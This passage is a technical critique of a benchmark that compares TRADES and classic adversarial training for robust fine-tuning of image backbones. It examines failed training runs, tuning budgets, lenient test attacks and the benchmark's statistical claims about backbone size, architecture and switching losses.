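The 8.5-point lead is surprisingly large. In the matched comparisons from random weights and in the TWINS experiments, TRADES gained little robust accuracy and lost about as much clean accuracy or more. Those studies used different values of β and different tests, so the figures need not match, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

The three non-robust versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny suggest one. They have the same architecture and differ only in their pretraining data:

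| Pretraining data | Classic AT, sum score | TRADES, sum score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 14.19 | 15.60 |
| ImageNet-22k | 13.12 | 15.07 |
| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | 8.97 | 16.49 |

The version pretrained on both datasets does best with TRADES but scores far below the other two with Classic AT. It is hard to see why combining two kinds of pretraining that each work would help with one loss and hurt so badly with the other. More likely, one or more of the Classic AT runs used poor settings or never learned the task.

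The gap looks similar for CoaT-Tiny, a small hybrid network that scores 15.83 with TRADES and 6.04 with Classic AT. A CLIP ViT-Base already fine-tuned on ImageNet scores 15.24 and 5.82, respectively. These two backbones, the third ConvNeXt-Tiny and one ViT-Small together account for about a third of TRADES's total lead. Without these four, TRADES is still ahead by an average of 6.4 points, so a few bad runs can't explain the whole lead.

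Repeating the runs would show how often this happens, but the benchmark seems to have trained each model once. Its 1,440 models, each tested on five input types, account for exactly the 7,200 accuracies it reports. Sampling error in the test images is a minor concern because it adds less than a point to an average over six datasets. The variation between training runs is unknown and could be large for any run close to failing. That variation could favor either loss on a particular backbone, but it would shift the overall result only if one loss tended to fail more often.

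The follow-up gives good reason to suspect Classic AT of such a tendency. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six of the same non-robust backbones with Classic AT at ε = 4/255, and several barely learned Aircraft or Cars. One was the ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k:

| Dataset | Fixed ε, clean / robust (%) | Gradually raised ε, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 |
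| Cars | 69.6 / 43.2 | 88.9 / 57.7 |

These four improvements would add about 1.4 to a sum score. TRADES leads by 1.9 on this backbone in the benchmark, and there could be more gains on the other 26 tests. So increasing ε gradually might close most or all of the gap. That assumes the benchmark's Classic AT run had the same trouble on Aircraft, which can't be determined from its total score. The schedule might also help TRADES, but nobody has published that experiment.

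Even if failed runs explain much of TRADES's lead, failing less often is an advantage for someone who fine-tunes with a fixed ε and has little time for tuning. But the lead would then not show that TRADES gives a much more robust model when both losses train successfully.

### Tuning may have favoured TRADES

Each combination of backbone, loss, protocol and dataset had its own hyperparameter search. In full fine-tuning, the search covered separate learning rates for the backbone and head, a further setting for each (presumably weight decay), and whether to use cosine learning-rate decay. It could run for up to 140 minutes on a single V100 GPU and dropped weak settings early.

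Heuillet and colleagues chose equal time over an equal number of trials because the largest models are nearly 20 times the size of the smallest, and people who fine-tune models also have limited computation. Their reason is sensible, but the choice puts TRADES at a slight disadvantage. Each of its updates takes about 9% more computation, on the earlier estimate, so it gets fewer trials.

The short budget probably hurts Classic AT more than TRADES. In the follow-up, a single 50-epoch run took 15 minutes to an hour on four H100s, which are much faster GPUs, even with only seven attack steps instead of ten. For the larger backbones, 140 minutes on one V100 was probably too short for even one complete run. The search therefore had to score many settings after only their first few epochs.

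If a network hasn't started to learn under Classic AT by then, the search can do little better than pick at random. Judging by the TRADES formula, a network should start learning sooner with that loss, which would give the search more information to work with. This is an inference, but it fits the erratic Classic AT scores.

The large batches add to the problem by reducing the number of updates. Each update used 1,042 images, more than the whole Flowers training set, so 50 epochs on Flowers amount to 50 updates. Cars, the largest dataset, gets only about 350 updates, while CUB had about 2,800 in the TWINS experiments. With so few updates, a model trained with a slower-starting loss has very little time to catch up, which again favours TRADES.

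The search also scored the settings for each loss by that loss's value on validation images. The different scales of the two losses did no harm, because TRADES and Classic AT losses were never compared with each other. However, the TRADES search used a target closer to the final score. The Classic AT search used the cross-entropy on images under the training attack, which corresponds to one of the five input types in that score. The TRADES loss also includes the clean cross-entropy, and two of the five input types, clean and corrupted images, involve no attack. Tuning both losses on the same quantity, such as the mean of clean and robust validation accuracy, would have avoided this mismatch.

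These validation losses were also noisy, because the search used only a quarter of each validation set, which on Land Use is 63 images, or three per class. This noise affects both classic adversarial training and TRADES, but it will have a larger effect on the one whose results depend more on its settings.

### A fixed β and a shared attack

Heuillet and colleagues fixed β at 1 so that TRADES would not have an extra setting to tune, and they note that 1 is a common baseline weight for KL terms in other fields. This choice seems to favour Classic AT, since TRADES might have done better on a given dataset with a different β.

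The benchmark's search could not have tuned β by minimising the TRADES loss. β multiplies a divergence that is never negative, so lowering β lowers the loss of a given model. The search would have pushed β towards zero and ended up with ordinary fine-tuning.

The handicap may be small in this benchmark. A low β puts more weight on clean accuracy, which suits a score where two of the five input types are free of attacks. At β = 6, TRADES might have done better on attacked images but had a lower total score. Training Classic AT with a smaller ε would also shift the balance towards clean accuracy, but the benchmark kept ε at 4/255, so it didn't tune the balance of either loss to the score.

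The benchmark used the same cross-entropy attack to generate training images for both losses, so it has no results for TRADES with its original KL attack. That attack could have helped or hurt TRADES. Judging by the 2024 study of unstable TRADES runs, the original version might have scored higher on clean images but given less trustworthy results under attack.

### The test attacks may be too lenient

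AutoAttack normally counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The benchmark's appendix instead describes an iterator that moves to the next kind of perturbation with each test image. If it works as described, the benchmark tests each image with one attack instead of four. About a quarter of the images would then be tested only with Square Attack, which usually lowers accuracy less than the others.

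Rotating the corruptions is not a problem, because the aim there is an average over different kinds of damage. But rotating the attacks overstates robustness, because it averages over them when the aim is to measure the worst case. Suppose the four attacks would leave a model with 50%, 51%, 54% and 60% accuracy if each ran on every image. Rotating them would give about 54%, while running all four on every image would give at most 50%.

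In the follow-up by Ngnawé and colleagues, APGD, a strong gradient attack, gives robust accuracy close to that of the full AutoAttack set for Classic AT. For a Swin-Base fine-tuned on Cars at a fixed ε of 4/255, they measured 31.9% robust accuracy with APGD and 29.9% with AutoAttack. With their schedule, the figures were 43.2% and 42.0%. Most of the overstatement would thus come from images tested only with a weaker attack. They report that evaluating a model over a range of attack sizes takes minutes with APGD and at least four hours with AutoAttack. Heuillet and colleagues say they used only 1,000 images because of the computation testing requires, and they present the rotation as a way to include diverse perturbations.

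It is unclear which loss a lenient test favors, because the earlier comparisons disagree about which one's accuracy drops more when AutoAttack replaces PGD. An error of a few points could reverse the ranking on backbones where the two losses perform similarly, but it could hardly produce an average lead of 8.5 points by itself.

### Clean and robust accuracy in one total

Neither score separates clean accuracy from robust accuracy, although the trade-off between them is central to choosing a loss. Of the 30 tests, 12 use clean or corrupted images and 18 use attacks. A loss could get the higher total by doing better on the 12 tests without attacks and no better on the 18 with them, which is a real possibility for TRADES at β = 1.

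The TRADES version of the best model has a summed score of 19.79. Perfect accuracy on all 12 unattacked tests would contribute 12, so it must average at least 43% on the attacked ones, which is substantial robustness. It leads the Classic AT version by 3.8. If both versions trained normally, it is implausible that the whole lead came from unattacked images, because Classic AT would have to be 32 points worse on them on average. However, failures on one or two datasets could produce much of such a gap.

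Heuillet and colleagues also measured the rank correlations between the five accuracies across the 80 combinations. Their absolute values average 0.80, where 1 would mean identical or exactly reversed rankings. This makes it less likely that TRADES leads on clean images alone. But the correlations mostly reflect the difference between good and bad backbones, and they could be just as high if TRADES gained clean accuracy and lost a little robustness on every backbone.

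The benchmark's code comes with the separate accuracies, so anyone could repeat the count of 40 pairs for clean images and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks without training another model.

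## When the advantage of TRADES grows, shrinks or reverses

TRADES does best in the benchmark on large backbones with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Its lead shrinks in the two protocols that use less compute, and Classic AT on a robust backbone gets the highest sum score in both. Classic AT also does slightly better than TRADES on average on older convolutional networks, even after 50 epochs.

The ranking tables in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* list every combination of backbone and loss, so one can count the winners for each condition. Each cell below gives the number of backbones on which TRADES has the higher Borda score, then the number on which it has the higher sum score.

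| Backbone size | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Head only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (18 backbones) | 17 / 18 | 11 / 15 | 12 / 15 |
| Medium (15) | 11 / 11 | 4 / 7 | 10 / 10 |
| Small (7) | 3 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| All (40) | 31 / 34 | 20 / 26 | 25 / 28 |

### Backbone size

Large backbones have 80 to 90 million parameters, medium ones 25 to 30 million, and small ones 5 to 10 million. (These are the labels in the ranking tables, which put one ViT-Base among the medium backbones. Moving it to the large ones would change the first column's Borda counts to 17 of 19 and 11 of 14.)

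After 50 epochs, the share of backbones on which TRADES beats Classic AT rises steadily with backbone size. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that TRADES is promising for large systems, where most people now use Classic AT. The difference between the large and small groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since a difference at least this strong would occur about once in eighty tries if size had no effect and the backbones were independent.

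But the three groups contain different architectures, so the count can't separate size from design. A better test is to compare two sizes of the same architecture with the same pretraining. The benchmark has nine such pairs. The table gives TRADES's lead in mean accuracy, in percentage points, after 50 epochs:

| Architecture and pretraining | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | 4.7 | 6.8 |
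| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-22k | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 25.1 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt, robust | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| EVA-02, self-supervised | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| DeiT, ImageNet-1k | 12.2 | −5.2 |

TRADES's lead over Classic AT is greater on the larger version in only three of the nine pairs. It averages 11.9 points on the smaller versions and 5.7 on the larger ones. Two of the smaller versions have leads above 20 points, probably because Classic AT failed on some datasets. Without those two pairs, the averages are 8.7 and 5.9 points. Nine pairs with one run each can't establish that size reduces the advantage, but they don't support the claim that size increases it.

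The rising count probably reflects which networks are in each group. Four of the seven small backbones (RegNetX, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileViT) are light networks with no larger relatives in the benchmark, and classic AT has the higher Borda score on all four. Someone choosing a loss for a large ConvNeXt can reasonably rely on the results for that backbone, but there is little reason to extend the trend to models with several hundred million parameters.

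### Architecture

Heuillet and colleagues' ranking table doesn't support their conclusion that convolutional and hybrid backbones benefit most from TRADES, while the two losses give equivalent results on attention-based ones (transformers). The figures below are the Borda lead divided by the number of tests (30), which is the average number of places by which TRADES outranks Classic AT on the same backbone.

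| Backbone type | Backbones where TRADES leads, Borda / sum | Average lead in places | Average lead in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (18) | 15 / 15 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Hybrid (6) | 5 / 6 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Convolutional (16) | 11 / 13 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| – ConvNeXt (11) | 11 / 11 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| – Other convolutional (5) | 0 / 2 | −5.0 | −2.1 |

TRADES outperforms classic adversarial training by as much on attention-based backbones as on convolutional ones. If the two losses were equally good and results on different backbones were independent, TRADES would have a less than 0.5% chance of winning at least 15 of 18 comparisons.

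The claim that the two losses are equivalent may come from the statistical test. Heuillet and colleagues compare the mean Borda scores of all attention-based models trained with TRADES and all those trained with Classic AT. The backbones in each group range from excellent to poor, and this variation can hide a consistent difference between the losses. Comparing the losses on each backbone removes most of this variation. A non-significant difference between two means also isn't evidence that they are equal.

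The large lead of TRADES on hybrids is an average over only six backbones, including CoaT-Tiny, where Classic AT scored suspiciously badly. Without CoaT-Tiny, the average lead falls from 15.4 to 11.9 points, about the same as on ConvNeXt.

Heuillet and colleagues explain the supposed advantage of TRADES on convolutional backbones by suggesting that it regularises them better than Classic AT does. They cite earlier work which found that convolutional networks tend to overfit local patterns. They didn't test this explanation, and the results within the convolutional group count against it. TRADES doesn't have the higher Borda score on any of the five convolutional backbones other than ConvNeXt (two ResNet-50s, RegNetX, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0). These five are at least as convolutional as ConvNeXt, whose design borrows heavily from transformers.

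One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which all five use and ConvNeXt doesn't. Under TRADES, its statistics depend on both clean and attacked images. The benchmark also builds its batches of 1,042 images by gradient accumulation, so the batch normalisation layers process only a small part of each batch at a time.

Two other results make this explanation less certain. CoAtNet also has batch norm in its convolutional blocks, yet TRADES leads by 14 to 19 points on all three versions. When only the head is trained, Classic AT has the higher sum score on all five of the older networks. If the benchmark froze the normalisation statistics along with the weights in that setting, mixing clean and attacked images couldn't be the cause there. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with frozen statistics under both losses would test the explanation with little compute.

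### Five epochs of training

When full fine-tuning is shortened to five epochs, a model gets only five updates on Flowers and 35 on Cars. Mean accuracy over all backbones and tests is 10.8% with TRADES and 6.3% with Classic AT.

The losses tie by Borda score, each leading on 20 backbones, but TRADES has the higher sum score on 26. The two scores disagree mostly because of models that have learned almost nothing. Of the 80 models, 34 have a mean accuracy below 5%, and 23 of those used Classic AT.

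The ConvNeXt-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet-1k has a sum score of 5.52 with TRADES and 0.96 with Classic AT, yet Classic AT has the higher Borda score, 1,049 against 985. To see how this can happen, suppose that one model gets 46% on each of the 12 tests without attacks and 0% on the 18 with them, for a sum score of 5.52. Another model guesses at random, which gives about 1% on most datasets. The guessing model loses the 12 tests by a wide margin and wins the 18 by about one percentage point. Since many other half-trained models also score zero under attack, that one point can raise the guessing model's rank by dozens of places.

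When both losses fail on a backbone, the models' ranks are weak evidence of which loss is better. Excluding those backbones leaves 22 on which at least one loss reached a mean accuracy of 10%. TRADES has the higher sum score on 18 of them.

Three of the four exceptions are robust backbones. After five epochs, TRADES leads Classic AT by an average of 5.3 points across the 35 non-robust backbones but trails by 1.8 on the five robust ones. A robust ConvNeXt-Tiny with Classic AT has the best sum score in this protocol, 7.73, compared with 6.07 for TRADES on the same backbone. On a robust ResNet-50, Classic AT scores 6.60 and TRADES scores 4.33.

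This pattern fits the delayed learning that Ngnawé and colleagues found with Classic AT on non-robust backbones. However, the results on robust backbones are uneven. TRADES still leads on the two large ones, but both losses did worse there than on the medium ones, so poor settings may have affected those results.

### Training only the head

When the backbone is frozen, TRADES beats Classic AT on 25 of 40 backbones by Borda score and on 28 by sum score. Its mean accuracy is 14.7%, compared with 11.4% for Classic AT.

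Most of this lead probably comes from accuracy on unattacked images. EVA-02 Base, a non-robust transformer, has a sum score of 8.11 with TRADES and 5.16 with Classic AT, but its Borda scores are nearly identical, at 948 and 953. EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES has a higher Borda score, 1,387, even though it performs no better than guessing overall. It could hardly outrank both EVA-02 models unless they did worse than guessing on most of the attacked tests. Nearly all of TRADES's lead on EVA-02 would then come from the 12 tests on clean and corrupted images, at about 25 percentage points per test.

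The formulas predict a similar result. TRADES lets a head make some use of features that an attack can reverse, and a frozen backbone can't replace those features. The resulting classifier is more accurate on clean images but no harder to fool, so the count of 28 to 12 is weak evidence for TRADES if the goal is robustness.

Robust backbones are the more relevant case because they keep some resistance to attack when frozen. TRADES leads on three of the five by either score, but Classic AT again has the best result, with a sum score of 9.13 on a robust DeiT-Small, compared with 6.97 for TRADES.

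Heuillet and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, with less compute, how a backbone will perform after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Training only the head with TRADES correlated best with the full result, better than five epochs of full fine-tuning or training only the head with Classic AT. Head-only training with TRADES can therefore help in choosing a backbone even when the resulting model isn't robust enough to deploy, but it doesn't help in choosing a loss.

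### Switching losses after robust pretraining

Heuillet and colleagues report that robust backbones benefit from fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best model with a robust backbone had switched losses on five of the six datasets. They call this advantage significant (binomial p = 0.041), although they found no significant difference between the average scores of switched and unswitched models (p = 0.42).

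All five robust backbones had been pretrained with Classic AT, so the models that switched losses for fine-tuning were exactly the ones fine-tuned with TRADES. The comparison therefore can't show whether a benefit comes from switching losses or from TRADES itself.

The p-value is also doubtful. If each winner has a probability $q$ of being a switched model by chance, the probability of at least five switched winners in six is

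$$P=6q^5(1-q)+q^6$$

Each backbone appears once with each loss, so half of the candidates are switched and $q$ should be 0.5. This gives a p-value of 7/64, or 0.109, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. The reported 0.041 corresponds to $q=0.4$, and nothing in the benchmark's design explains that value.

Even the figure of 0.109 is valid only if the six winners are independent, but the same ten models compete on every dataset. The robust ConvNeXt-Base with TRADES has a sum score of 16.63, almost two points above the next-best robust model. That model alone could have won most of the datasets. If so, the five wins would mainly be evidence that one model was good.

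The non-robust backbones serve as a rough control, because fine-tuning them involves no switch. By Borda score, TRADES leads on 27 of 35 non-robust backbones (77%) and on four of the five robust ones (80%). Its average lead in accuracy is 8.9 points on non-robust backbones and 5.7 on robust ones. If switching added a benefit, TRADES would probably gain more on the robust backbones. The results show no sign of such a benefit, but they don't rule it out, because classic AT's failures on non-robust backbones could mask it.

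Classic AT beats TRADES on only one of the robust backbones, ResNet-50, where it leads by 6.5 points. In the TWINS experiments, which also used a robust ResNet-50, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by several points and barely improved accuracy under AutoAttack. The agreement is only suggestive because the two studies used different values of β and different attack limits.

A proper test of switching would need some backbones pretrained with TRADES and others with Classic AT, with each backbone fine-tuned separately with both losses. If switching matters, Classic AT should do better than TRADES on the backbones pretrained with TRADES.

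### Failed runs or a steady margin

The published totals don't separate datasets, but they allow a rough estimate of how much of TRADES's lead failed runs could explain. The ε schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues fixed a failed ConvNeXt-Base run on Aircraft, raising accuracy by 71 points on clean images and 34 under attack. If the change is the same on corrupted images as on clean ones, and the same under the other two attack norms as under $\ell_\infty$, a failure of that kind lowers the sum score by about 2.4. TRADES's average lead across all 40 backbones is 2.5, so one such failure per Classic AT model, on one dataset out of six, would be enough to produce nearly all of it.

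CLIP backbones, which the schedule also rescued, fit this explanation well. In the benchmark, TRADES beats classic adversarial training on all five CLIP-pretrained backbones, by an average of 17.5 points. Its average lead on the other 35 backbones is 7.2 points.

TRADES leads on 34 of 40 backbones, which is more than occasional failures of Classic AT would explain, since the losses would then be about even on the other backbones. On the eleven ConvNeXts, its lead ranges from 4.7 to 25.1 points. Most likely, TRADES has a fairly steady advantage of perhaps five points on ConvNeXt, and failures of Classic AT add to it on some versions. Part of the steady advantage could come from Classic AT learning the harder datasets late in every run.

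It is harder to say how much of the 50-epoch lead comes from robust accuracy, particularly for smaller backbones. The average rank correlation between accuracies on the five input types is 0.85 among large backbones, 0.68 among medium ones and 0.61 among small ones. A high total for a large backbone is therefore a reasonable sign that it also does well under attack. For a small backbone, the loss with the higher total could more easily have the lower robust accuracy.
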